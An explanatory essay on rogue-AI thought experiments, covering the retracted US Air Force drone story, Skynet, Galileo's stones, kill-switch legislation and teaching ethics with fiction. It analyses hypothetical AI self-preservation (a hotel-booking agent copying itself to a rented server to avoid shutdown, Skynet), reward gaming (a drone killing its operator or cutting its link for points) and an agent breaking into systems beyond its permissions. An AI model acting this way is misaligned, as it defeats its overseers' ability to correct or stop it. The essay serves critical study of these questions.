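# Rogue-AI thought experiments in teaching, team exercises and regulation

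## Two uses of a rogue-AI story

Rogue-AI thought experiments are imagined cases in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts against the people responsible for it. Teachers use them to open discussions of ethics and engineering, organisations use them to rehearse crises, and politicians cite them for and against new laws. The best-known rogue-AI story is *The Terminator*, a 1984 film in which a military computer tries to exterminate humanity. Hardly anyone objects to using such stories to get people to think, but people disagree about whether a story about something that has never happened can also be a reason to expect it or to legislate against it. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel accidentally started a small dispute of this kind.

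### Colonel Hamilton's drone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a London summit on air and space combat. The host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, published a recap and, according to Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone*, titled the excerpt about his talk "Is Skynet here already?" (Skynet is the computer in *The Terminator*). The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”* has the fullest record of what the society first reported. Hamilton described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final yes or no on each strike. The drone earned points by destroying sites, so a "no" from the operator kept it from earning points. "So what did it do?" Hamilton said. "It killed the operator." He said the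 trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone attacked the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) recounts that snippets of the recap spread on Twitter. On 2 June the society added a notice to its page saying that Hamilton had told it he "mis-spoke". He said the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never tested a weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in software. The Air Force also issued a denial. Its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, called the remarks "anecdotal" and, as quoted in Navy Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023), "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". The two descriptions are an odd match, since an anecdote normally recounts something that happened.

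The original story continued to circulate. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, traced an Instagram video that still presented the killing as fact on the day of the correction. Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* now opens with the retraction, but its web address still repeats the original claim. There is also a little doubt about the denial. The War Zone noted that a headquarters press office might not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base in Florida. Full Fact, in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), could neither check every simulation the Air Force may have run nor find out who invented the thought experiment. But the only known source for the test has retracted the account, so there is no evidence that anyone ran it.

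Hamilton stood by the point of the story. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment, "nor would we need to in order to realize that this is a plausible ...". Both halves of his story do follow from the scoring rule, as an invented example shows. If ten missile sites are worth one point each and the operator vetoes three of the strikes, an obedient drone scores seven, while a drone that kills the operator and then strikes every site scores ten. A five-point penalty for killing the operator cuts the second score to five, which is worse than obeying, but destroying the tower carries no penalty, so a drone that does that instead still scores ten.

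These conclusions follow only if the drone may treat silence as permission. A drone that needs a positive "go" before each strike, and cannot override that requirement, scores nothing once the link is dead, so it has no reason to cut the link. The War Zone also asked whether the drone could rewrite its own parameters, and why the designers would rely on lost points when they could have blocked attacks on friendly forces outright. Calling the story "plausible" can therefore mean two claims of different strength. One is that a badly designed scoring rule would favour attacking the operator, which anyone can check on paper. The other is that an air force would build and field such a drone, and the arithmetic is not evidence for or against that.

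### Heuristic and evidential use

In the last days of May, the society's recap gave readers an argument about scoring rules and a report that a real training run had gone the way the argument predicts. After 2 June, they had only the argument. The plot was the same in both versions, but nobody could honestly cite the second as evidence that the events had happened.

Heuristic use means using a scenario to find questions, gaps and options, without treating it as a reason to believe that the events will happen. The drone story is very good for this because it quickly leads to the question of what an armed drone should do when its control link goes silent. Engineers need an answer even if no drone ever attacks its own side, since jamming and bad weather also break links. Evidential use means offering a scenario as support for a claim about what is true or likely. "The Air Force simulated this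 and the drone killed its operator, so these drones are dangerous" is an evidential use, but its premise has been retracted. Philosophers draw a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) reports that few would object to imagined cases that illustrate or teach, and that the controversy starts when people use them to investigate reality.

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Statisticians express the size of this difference as a likelihood ratio. Wet pavements support the claim that it rained, because pavements are wet more often after rain than otherwise. A real training run in which a drone turned on its operator would support the claim that scoring rules of this kind produce such behaviour, since that result is more likely if they do than if they don't. The existence of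 *The Terminator* is not evidence about whether twenty-first-century AI systems will resist control, because a studio would have filmed the script in 1984 either way.

Viewers can check an argument made in a film against the real world. If a character explains that nobody can switch off a computer network because it has no single plug, a viewer can check whether the premises hold for real networks. Hamilton's own judgement may also be evidence. Because he tests autonomous aircraft for a living, he may be somewhat more likely to call an outcome plausible when it is than when it isn't. If so, his opinion carries some weight, but that weight comes from his experience and not from the story he uses to express it.

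People sometimes expect a future because they can imagine it. In *La apuesta de Trump por la IA inquieta a estadounidenses*, Golding quotes a user of the social network X who argued in September 2026 that anything a human being can imagine can happen and sooner or later will, so *The Terminator* is by now a documentary series. This principle contradicts itself, because people can also imagine a future in which no machine ever escapes human control, and that future rules out the one in *The Terminator*.

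### Thought experiment, scenario, forecast, simulation, exercise

Hamilton's slip was possible partly because people use several words for imagined events interchangeably. The examples use one drone to show how these words differ. The dates and figures in the examples are made up.

| Term | What it is | A rogue-drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Thought experiment | An imagined case that tests a claim or draws out what follows from assumptions | Suppose a drone scores only for destroyed sites and a person can veto strikes. Does it score more by obeying or by cutting the link? |
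| Scenario | A described course of events; a speculative scenario has not happened, and nobody has established its probability | In 2031 a drone on a night flight destroys its own control tower, strikes a target its operator had vetoed and flies on towards a town. |
| Forecast | A claim that something will happen by a date, or has a stated chance of happening | "There is a 1 per cent chance that an armed drone attacks its own side's control link before 2035." |
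| Simulation | A model, usually in software, that runs by set rules and gives results its builders did not write in | Engineers train a virtual drone under the scoring rule and count how often it hits the tower in 1,000 runs. |
| Exercise | A rehearsal in which people respond to a scripted crisis; in a tabletop exercise they do so by discussion, in assigned roles | A facilitator tells six officers that a drone has stopped answering. They have forty minutes to decide who may order it shot down. |

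In practice, they differ in how each can be wrong. The 2031 scenario contains no claim that events in 2031 could refute, whereas a forecaster has a record that others can score. A simulation produces real observations, but only of the virtual drone, and applying them to an aircraft requires a separate argument. An exercise produces observations about the officers but none about drones, because the facilitator wrote the drone's behaviour beforehand.

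Many people use "thought experiment" more loosely than the table does, for any hypothetical situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this too broad and describes four steps: picturing a situation, letting it run or doing something to it, seeing what happens, and drawing a conclusion. The drone story fits that description well enough. The problem was that Hamilton told it in the past tense with "we" as the subject, which is how people report tests.

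### What *The Terminator* adds, and what loss of control needs

In the film, the US military has handed its defences to Skynet, a computer network that comes to regard all humans as a threat and starts a nuclear war. The survivors fight back, and in 2029 the machines are close to defeat, so they send a humanoid killing machine, a Terminator, back to Los Angeles in 1984 to murder Sarah Connor before she can give birth to the leader of the human resistance. A soldier follows it to protect her. The 1991 sequel adds what most people remember as the beginning of the story, when Skynet becomes self-aware, its alarmed operators try to shut it down, and it launches the missiles.

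AI researchers and officials concerned with these risks mostly speak of loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. This does not require the humanoid robots, hatred or conscious machines of the films. Software with access to networks can do damage without a body, and the drone in the arithmetic above harms the operator because of the difference between ten points and seven. Hamilton spoke of the system "realizing" things, which suggests consciousness, but a training process that strengthens whatever scores well would give the same result without it. For the purpose of argument, a Terminator-style scenario is one in which an AI acts against human control and does catastrophic harm, with or without robots and malice.

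The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, already takes this approach. It would let the federal government order large developers to restrict or shut down a dangerous system. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists triggers that include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, concealing its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. A program in a data centre could do all of these, and an official could check for them without holding any view on machine consciousness. Senator Mark Warner went further in separating the worry from the film. In an interview carried in The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*, he called talk of human extinction "over the top" but also described swarms of AI agents taking over a bank, a water system or a hospital.

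### One film, a warning and a dismissal

In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US armed forces, described a problem he called the Terminator Conundrum. According to The War Zone, he asked what happens once a machine "can inflict mortal harm and is empowered by artificial intelligence". He used the film as shorthand for a problem he considered unresolved, then asked how anyone would know what was going on inside such a weapon.

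Ten years later, Vice President JD Vance used the same film to dismiss the subject. After a White House meeting with technology executives in September 2026, he said that many Americans hear "AI" and think of Skynet, with terminators seizing the nuclear weapons and robots killing people. "And that's just not gonna happen," he said, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*.

Both uses work because the film combines a general mechanism, a powerful system that its owners cannot stop, with many fictional details. Selva was referring to the mechanism, while Vance rejected the details. He may well be right about those, but ruling out marching robots does not address Warner's water system. Vance did acknowledge other dangers, namely careless developers and models that help hackers break into systems. He may have meant carelessness to include an AI agent that breaks into another company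 against its operators' wishes, as OpenAI said in July 2026 that one of its own had done. The disagreement depends on that case, and it is unclear from his remarks whether he meant to include it.

Often the film contributes less than that. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, opposing limits on the states' power to regulate AI, complained of property seizures "to link the future Skynet." Her worries in FOX 13 News' *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill* were jobs and land, and the sentence would lose nothing without Skynet. On the other side, the R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), by the columnist Steven Greenhut, mainly argues that governments which struggle with the computers of a motor-vehicle department cannot hope to control systems that baffle their own makers. That may be true, but the argument doesn't depend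 on whether terminators are coming. The political scientist Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, offers the forgiving explanation that history has few examples of new technology threatening the world, so experts and citizens alike reach for the fictional examples that come most easily to mind.

### Classroom, exercise, statute

How much it matters if people mistake a thought experiment for a real test depends on the setting. A teacher who presents Hamilton's drone as a real test misinforms thirty students, but she can correct the mistake the following week. If she presents it as a thought experiment, the worst outcome is that the class spends an hour on a dull example.

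An organisation that rehearses for a rogue drone uses staff time, and may later spend money and adopt new procedures as a result. If its actual problem turns out to be a stolen password, it has prepared for the wrong emergency, though the exercise is rarely a complete waste. Officers may discover that nobody in the room knows who can ground the aircraft, and that gap needs closing whatever causes the next emergency. But the exercise gives them no reason to think a drone is likely to go rogue.

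A law applies even to people who never accepted the story behind it, carries penalties, and takes another vote to undo. Legislators can also go wrong by doing nothing, which is seldom true of a teacher choosing examples. In September 2026 Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill that would have required safety mechanisms against AI catastrophes. Golding reports that his reason was that Congress risks setting the technology back by decades if it rushes in before understanding it. That same month, Warner found even a bipartisan bill too focused on reporting after the fact. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back," he told Reuters. The two senators disagree about which mistake would be worse, and retelling the drone story won't settle that.

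## What an imagined case can establish on its own

Colonel Hamilton's point about scoring rules could be made with arithmetic alone, without a drone. Philosophers have long argued about how thinking can teach us about the world when it adds no observations. In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo groups thought experiments with other ways of learning without new input, such as explaining something to oneself or comparing two cases. The example philosophers use most often is about falling stones.

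### Galileo's two stones

Aristotle held that a body ten times as heavy as another falls ten times as fast. Galileo attacked this rule in a passage of his 1638 dialogue, which Fowler reprints in *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration*. Galileo's spokesman, Salviati, supposes that a large stone falls at a speed of eight and a small one at a speed of four, and then ties them together. The slow stone should hold back the fast one, so the pair should fall at less than eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so by Aristotle's rule it should also fall at more than eight, which is a contradiction.

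Salviati needs no new data because his argument only combines beliefs that his opponent, Simplicio, already accepts. Galileo also drew a positive conclusion, that large and small bodies fall at the same speed if they have the same specific gravity, meaning that they weigh the same for a given volume. Many retellings drop this condition. El Skaf (2018), in *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*, takes it as a sign that Galileo meant the stones only to rule out weight by itself as a cause of differences in speed. Galileo dealt with the material of the bodies in separate arguments, and his conclusion about it changed between about 1590 and 1638. In air, a real cannonball does land slightly ahead of a musket ball, and Salviati concedes a gap of two finger-breadths.

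The dialogue also raises the question at issue in the Hamilton affair, whether a described test was ever run. Simplicio assumes that Aristotle tried the experiment, because Aristotle wrote that "we see" the heavier body fall faster. Salviati greatly doubts that he ever did.

### Where the knowledge comes from

John Norton's *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* argues that a thought experiment is just an ordinary argument in picturesque form. Thinking can only rearrange what people already know, so any knowledge of nature in the conclusion must have come from the premises, some of which are so familiar that nobody states them. The colourful details don't affect the result (the elevator in Einstein's thought experiment could be wood or steel). A reader can therefore test a thought experiment by writing it out as numbered premises, including the unstated ones, and believing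 the conclusion only as far as they support it.

Norton applied the test to Galileo's stones and found a gap in the argument. The contradiction follows from what Simplicio believes, but the conclusion that everything falls at the same speed needs a further premise, that speed depends on weight alone. El Skaf quotes Norton as saying that this last step looks like "a clumsy fudge or a stumble".

The test also helps when two thought experiments contradict each other, as they often do. In *On Thought Experiments*, Norton (2004) imagines a rod cut from a metal plate, so that it exactly fits the slot it leaves behind, then flying towards the slot at an angle and at enormous speed. According to special relativity, moving objects shrink in the direction of their motion. From the plate's point of view the rod is moving, so it shrinks and slips through. From the rod's point of view the slot is moving,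 so the slot shrinks and the rod gets stuck. The numbered version contains an assumption that rod and slot stay parallel from both points of view, and relativity implies that they don't. Without that assumption the rod passes through either way, so the apparent contradiction is no reason to doubt relativity or the shrinking it predicts.

James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, thinks Galileo achieved more than a rearrangement. Galileo moved from Aristotle's theory to his own without new observations. His result isn't a truth of logic either, because objects might have fallen at speeds that depended on their colour. Tying two red stones together does not make a redder stone, so in that world the contradiction would never arise. Brown concludes that in a few special cases the mind grasps a law of nature directly, much as some mathematicians believe they perceive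 mathematical objects. Norton objects that nobody could rely on such a faculty, because nobody can say when it fails, as people can with eyesight in poor light. It therefore can't be used to decide between thought experiments with conflicting results. Even if Brown is right, he claims the power only for a small number of cases about general laws, and whether a particular computer will defy its operators is not a question about a general law.

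Tamar Gendler's position lies between these two. In *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998), she argues that reasoning about particular things in an imagined scene can justify conclusions that a plain argument from the same information would not. In a later article, *Thought Experiments Rethought—and Reperceived*, she argues that mental images can contribute to this by producing beliefs in roughly the way observation does, fallibly but sometimes reliably enough to justify them.

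The mental-model view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the most popular, is related to Gendler's. Its supporters think that a reader uses the narrative as instructions for building a mental model of the situation, then runs the model to see what happens. People do something like this when they judge whether a sofa will fit round the bend in a staircase. Applying the result to the real staircase is a further step. El Skaf and Stuart explain in *Scientific Models and Thought Experiments* that, for scientific models, many philosophers think this step is justified only if the model represents its target, for instance by resembling it in the relevant respects.

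People can draw on experience when they imagine moving furniture, but not when they imagine an AI like Skynet. A viewer who pictures Skynet becoming aware as its operators try to shut it down will probably model its mind on the human minds they know, and assume it feels fear or hatred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett similarly objects that thought experiments too often rely on prejudice and everyday "folk concepts". Kathleen Wilkes, who distrusted imagined cases about personal identity, wanted philosophers to use "science fact rather than science fiction" and to respect the known laws of nature. Her rule seems too strict, since physicists learn a good deal by asking what would happen to the stars under a different law of gravity. But she was right that a case described in little detail gives people little to reason from, and a film doesn't need to explain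 how its computer works.

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, held that thought experiments can improve the thinker's own concepts. He cited Galileo, who used them to show Aristotelians that they had confused average speed with speed at an instant. As Binini, Huemer and Molinari note, Kuhn concluded that such cases add to people's conceptual apparatus and do not provide information about nature, though he then refused to draw a clear distinction between the two. Norton accepts that thought experiments can change concepts in this way but adds that ordinary arguments can too. For example, Bertrand Russell overturned the early theory of sets with a few lines of reasoning about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves.

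Kuhn's account fits the useful part of the Skynet story rather well. People easily confuse "it wants to live" with "it acts in ways that keep it switched on", and an imagined case is a good way to separate the two.

### Refuting a "must"

The philosopher Roy Sorensen sorts thought experiments by the kind of claim they refute. A necessity refuter is a case in which something happens that a theory says is impossible. Philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier described people who had a justified true belief by luck and did not seem to have knowledge. A typical example is someone who reads the correct time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. One such case refutes the definition. A possibility refuter shows that a supposed possibility is inconsistent, as when an all-powerful God tries to make a stone too heavy for that God to lift.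 Galileo's tied stones seem to be a possibility refuter.

A necessity refuter does not have to be likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares some thought experiments of this sort to a defence lawyer, who only needs an alternative account of the evidence plausible enough to leave the jury in doubt. The stopped-clock case, for example, works as a counterexample even though clocks rarely stop at a convenient moment. A very improbable story can therefore refute a claim that contains "must", "never" or "only if", but it does not support a claim that contains "will" or "probably".

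### Skynet as a numbered argument

Apart from the time travel and gunfights, the story of Skynet consists of five premises. Some are conceptual, so a person can settle them by working out what the terms imply, while others are empirical and require observation.

1. The system has a goal, in the sense that it picks whichever actions best serve some outcome. (Empirical)
2. Switching the system off would frustrate that goal. (Conceptual, once the goal is known)
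3. The system can foresee this. (Empirical)
4. The system has the means to resist. (Empirical)
5. Nobody stops it. (Empirical)

Therefore the system resists being switched off, and succeeds.

An invented hotel-booking agent, a program that runs reservations without supervision, shows why the premises divide this way. Suppose its goal is to fill every room by Friday. We can tell without an experiment that it cannot fill rooms while it is off. If its goal is instead to fill rooms for as long as the manager wants it to, being switched off by the manager does not conflict with that goal. The example cannot show which of these goals, if either, a real program has acquired. That depends on the program, and its makers may have intended one goal and produced the other.

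Systems also differ in foresight. A thermostat has a goal in a limited sense but does not represent its own off switch. Their means differ too. The film's generals give Skynet control of the nation's defences, whereas the booking agent might have an email account and a company credit card, which might be enough to rent another computer and move there. Whether anybody stops it depends on people and equipment outside the system, such as a night porter who notices odd charges, a bank that blocks the card, or a server company that checks its customers.

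The conclusion does not follow from the five premises. The agent could have a goal, foresee that being switched off would prevent it from achieving that goal, have the means to resist and face no opposition, yet still let the manager switch it off because it has a rule against interfering with the manager that outweighs its goal of full rooms. The argument needs a sixth premise, that nothing in the system outweighs its reason to resist. This premise is empirical, like the one Norton found missing from the argument for Galileo's positive conclusion. Identifying it may be the most useful result of the exercise, since engineers can try to build systems for which it is false.

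If the completed argument is coherent, it shows that a machine could resist shutdown without malice, contrary to a common claim. On a Thursday night with nine rooms empty, the hotel manager decides to switch the agent off, and the agent copies itself to a rented server and goes on taking bookings. None of the six premises mentions hatred, and the agent bears nobody any ill will. The case would refute the claim even if no such agent ever existed. Someone might object that having a goal already means wanting something in the full human sense. Even if it does, an agent can badly want full hotel rooms without being malicious.

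The case gives no reason to think that any real system will resist. Five of the six premises require facts about a particular system and the people around it. Researchers can test some of these on real systems, but a screenwriter just writes them into the script. Another screenwriter could start with the same computer, missiles and alarmed operators, and have someone press the switch and shut the computer down. That plot would be just as coherent. Both films can show possible outcomes, but they conflict as predictions, and a viewer cannot tell from the scripts which to believe. Norton observes that supporters of virtually every scientific theory, including profoundly false ones, have found thought experiments in its favour.

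### From "if" to "must act now"

People who campaign for or against laws seldom stop at arguing that something is possible. In *If and Then* (2007), an article about the ethics of nanotechnology, Alfred Nordmann described how they go further. A writer begins by saying that if a device ever made it possible to enhance the human brain, troubling consequences would follow. By the end of the passage, the writer treats those consequences as a problem that demands attention today, although nobody has offered any evidence that such a device will exist. Nordmann also regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource, and thought that writers who devote it to incredible futures have less of it for technologies already in use.

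The AI version might be, "If a system became much cleverer than its operators, it could get round any off switch, so Congress must act before that happens." The part before "so" may well be true, but to reach the conclusion a speaker also needs some view of how likely such a system is and how soon it might arrive, and a reason to think that an act of Congress would help.

Two replies defend speculation without really defending this slide. In *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008), Rebecca Roache argued that ethicists would misdirect their attention if they focused only on the most likely prospects, because an unlikely development may matter more than a likely one. Thinking about remote cases can also help people work out what they value while they can still influence which technologies get built. Armin Grunwald, who works on technology assessment, conceded more. In *From Speculative Nanoethics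 to Explorative Philosophy of Nanotechnology* (2010), he treated far-off speculation as exploration, which can clarify concepts and prepare questions but can't provide concrete guidance on what to do now. He also thought that visions of the future themselves need critical examination, since they affect public debate and research policy long before anyone knows whether they will come true.

Roache is right that low probability alone is not enough reason to ignore something. But anyone who appeals to the size of the stakes should also give at least a rough idea of the odds, because otherwise the worst scenario would always take priority. Grunwald's reply comes close to distinguishing heuristic from evidential use, and Nordmann's objection works mainly against evidential use. The objection also weakens whenever part of the "if" comes true. If OpenAI's account of its own agent's break-in is accurate,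 it is no longer pure conjecture, at least for that system, that a system can find means its operators never intended it to have, but the rest of the Skynet argument is as conditional as before.

### The ticking bomb

Defenders of torture have a favourite thought experiment, and its critics have studied closely how it misleads. The police have caught a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city. Time is short, and he will reveal the bomb's location only under torture. Many people who abhor torture feel forced to say the police should torture him, and advocates of a legal exception then treat that answer as support for their policy.

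The philosopher Henry Shue warned in *Torture* (1978) that artificial cases make bad ethics, much as hard cases make bad law. In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006) he explained that the ticking-bomb story assumes the police have the right man, he talks promptly and truthfully, and the emergency is a rare exception. Real police cannot count on any of this. The story also omits the trained torturers that torture requires in practice, and the organisation that keeps them ready. A government that wants to torture effectively once in a generation would have to maintain that capacity all the time.

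In *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005), the philosopher of law David Luban focused on the uncertainty that the ticking-bomb story leaves out. Real interrogators have a suspect who may know something about a plot that may exist. Anyone who accepted torture in the story because it saves lives now has to decide how far to apply that reasoning. A 1 per cent chance of saving a thousand people equals ten lives saved on average, so they must decide whether that justifies torturing nine people. That question doesn't arise in the story because everyone in it is certain.

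In Sorensen's terms, the ticking bomb is a necessity refuter. It may refute the claim that torture is wrong in every conceivable case, though some philosophers would dispute even that. But a statute governs officials who cannot tell whether they face a real ticking-bomb case or one of the many that only resemble it.

Rogue-AI stories share some of this fault. The audience usually knows that the machine has turned on its makers, which no official would know. Someone deciding whether to order a shutdown under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act might have a few strange log entries, a developer who insists they come from a harmless bug, and a hospital that depends on the system. A scenario in which the order is obviously right and works at once leaves out the harm a false alarm could do. It also leaves out the institution that would have to employ the inspectors, give them access to the developer's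 computers, and prevent a government from using its power over dangerous systems against companies it dislikes.

But uncertainty affects the two cases differently. If the police are unsure whether they have the right man, the argument for torturing him mostly fails, because what he knows was the only excuse for hurting him. Operators who are unsure whether a system would obey a shutdown order already have a problem and a good reason to test the switch, even without a story in which the system certainly rebels.

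How much harm the idealisation does therefore depends on what someone uses the story to justify. Testing the off switch takes little time or money and would be sensible even if the only danger were a software fault. A power to seize a company's data centres on suspicion is harder to justify this way, because its advocates need the official in the story to be right about the system and to act in time, and the scriptwriter stipulated both.

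Sceptics also imagine idealised cases. The objection that "somebody would just pull the plug" assumes that somebody has noticed the trouble and can reach the plug, and that the system has not yet copied itself elsewhere.

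## Teaching with rogue-AI stories, and how stories distort judgement

Many computing lecturers teach ethics from case studies, and some have switched to science fiction. Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Report*, argue that a case study skips the hardest part, which is noticing the ethical problem, because its writer has already picked it out. A character in a story is usually busy with something else when the problem turns up, as a working programmer would be. A story set in a strange place also lets a class discuss war or elections without everyone repeating opinions they already hold.

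### What students read and what they do

Their report covers six North American universities that taught from the same textbook, which combines chapters on ethical theory with twelve science fiction stories. At the University of Illinois Chicago, computer science students must take the course. They learn a theory such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on everyone's welfare, and then describe a story in its terms. At Carleton University in Canada, groups take on roles connected with a story and argue from them. Students at the University of Michigan-Flint must restate a classmate's view before criticising it, and they finish by writing a code of ethics for a new technology such as image generation.

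Some of the fiction in such courses is about dependence on machines rather than rebellion. Emanuelle Burton, Judy Goldsmith and Nicholas Mattei also wrote *Using “The Machine Stops” for Teaching Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. In E. M. Forster's 1909 story, people live underground and depend on a machine for everything until it breaks down. An instructor interviewed for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), by contrast, pairs a philosophy book with three stories of rebellion: *Ex Machina*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Rossum's Universal Robots*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot" and ends with the robots wiping out nearly everyone.

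Casey Fiesler, who teaches technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, has her students invent rules and stories themselves. In How We Get to Next, she describes an exercise in which a class drafted rules for robots and had to decide, for example, who is liable for them and what happens to ownership once they are superintelligent. Her best-known exercise is the Black Mirror Writers Room, named after the television series about technology going wrong. *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination* (Klassen and Fiesler, 2022) sets out the steps. Small groups choose a current technology or issue, work out where it might go next and whom it might harm, choose a main character and write the blurb for an episode. Then they discuss a "Light Mirror" version, in which people prevent the harm. Fiesler's plan for a public session, *The Black Mirror Writers' Room*, includes the question of what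 regulators, designers or anyone else could do now to avoid the bad ending.

When students write the plots themselves, they rarely write about killer robots. The instructors whom Klassen and Fiesler interviewed mostly remembered episodes about the pandemic, jobs, surveillance and medicine. In one episode, an autistic character who doesn't make eye contact struggles to impress an automated interviewer and so can't get a job anywhere. The episode most like Skynet was about a home assistant that imposes stricter and stricter routines until its owner is a prisoner in the house. A group of students had, without prompting, written a story about losing control of an AI that has no malice towards its owner.

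Fiesler wants the exercises to give students practice in noticing consequences, which is heuristic use. In a passage that Boing Boing (2018) reprinted, she wrote that "we shouldn't actually be designing regulation for technology that may or may not arrive".

### Whether students learn more this way

Students mostly like these courses, but there is little evidence that they learn more from stories than from anything else. At Chicago, about 75 per cent reported more empathy or compassion in their final reflections or course evaluations. At Tulane University, where the textbook supplied two weeks of a course for 150 people, students rated the course materials 4.6 out of 5, and 35 of the 98 who completed the evaluation singled out the readings and worksheets. Carleton's course averaged 4.73 out of 5. However, some Chicago students found the course too much like an English class, many at the University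 of Kentucky read the stories and skipped the chapters, and some at Simmons University wanted a system they could simply apply to tell right from wrong.

The results Burton and colleagues present are ratings, comments and the teachers' impressions. They don't include a comparison with a similar class that used case studies, or a test of what students could do before and after. The evidence for the Writers Room comes from interviews with twelve instructors, whom Klassen and Fiesler found largely among people who had publicly said they used the exercise. Teachers who tried it once and gave it up had less reason to come forward. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), which Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei wrote with three others, claims that science fiction improves learning and retention, but it states this as a position, not a finding.

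A fair test would be relatively easy to design. A department could teach half its students from stories and half from case studies. Six months later, it could give everyone the plans for an unfamiliar product with a hidden ethical problem and count how many students in each group notice it. This would measure whether students still spot hazards after the course has ended, as Burton and her colleagues hope they will.

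The psychologist Markus Appel and his co-authors did run an experiment with a control group, though on a different question. People who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterwards than people who watched another film. That understanding may still be wrong, because screenwriters have no duty to portray robots accurately.

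### Learning from a story that is false

A child can learn multiplication from a problem about a man who buys sixty watermelons. Nobody needs to believe the man is real, because the child learns a relation between numbers and uses it on something else.

*2001: A Space Odyssey* can work in the same way. HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship, learns that the crew plan to disconnect it, kills most of them and refuses to open the doors to the last astronaut, who is outside. A student can ask why HAL controlled the doors that the crew might have to pass through to switch it off. This is bad design even if the computer has no motives, since an ordinary fault could lock the same doors. The student can then look at a real data centre, where the electronic locks may depend on the network that the engineers are trying to shut down.

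Extreme cases can also make cause and effect easier to see. In a realistic accident report, the operators may be tired, the manual out of date and the alarm broken, so a beginner can't tell which of these mattered. A writer inventing an extreme case can leave out all but one cause.

Students may also come away believing things that are true only in the film. Students who learn from Skynet that an AI's goal can conflict with its off switch have learned something useful. But if they also learn that the trouble begins when a computer becomes self-aware, they will look for the wrong warning signs.

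### What the stories do to opinion

Critics of rogue-AI stories worry more about the public than about students. They often complain that films about killer robots have frightened people out of thinking sensibly about military technology. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this and summarised the results in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, and tested whether calling them "killer robots" changed the responses. They also asked which science fiction films and series people had seen. Half answered the film questions first, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered them last.

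Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and still more opposed if the film questions came first. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong but give no figure in their summary. The order of the questions was random, so the reminder probably did influence the heavy viewers. But people chose how much science fiction to watch, and heavy viewers may differ in other ways that affect their views on weapons. Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey that including "killer robots" in the name of a ban campaign did not change support for it.

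Michael Horowitz, whose experiments built on Carpenter's, replied to her in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that public support for autonomous weapons rises when people hear that the weapons are necessary. An argument about military need may therefore influence more people than a frightening name does.

Another complaint is that talk of an AI catastrophe distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. In a 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* discusses, *Nature*'s editors told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They ran the first in February 2024 with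 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

Some participants read five news headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter, though not every study included every question.

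The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the average rating, with the adjusted P value in brackets. This is roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction three or four would fall below that threshold by chance even if all were false.

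| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

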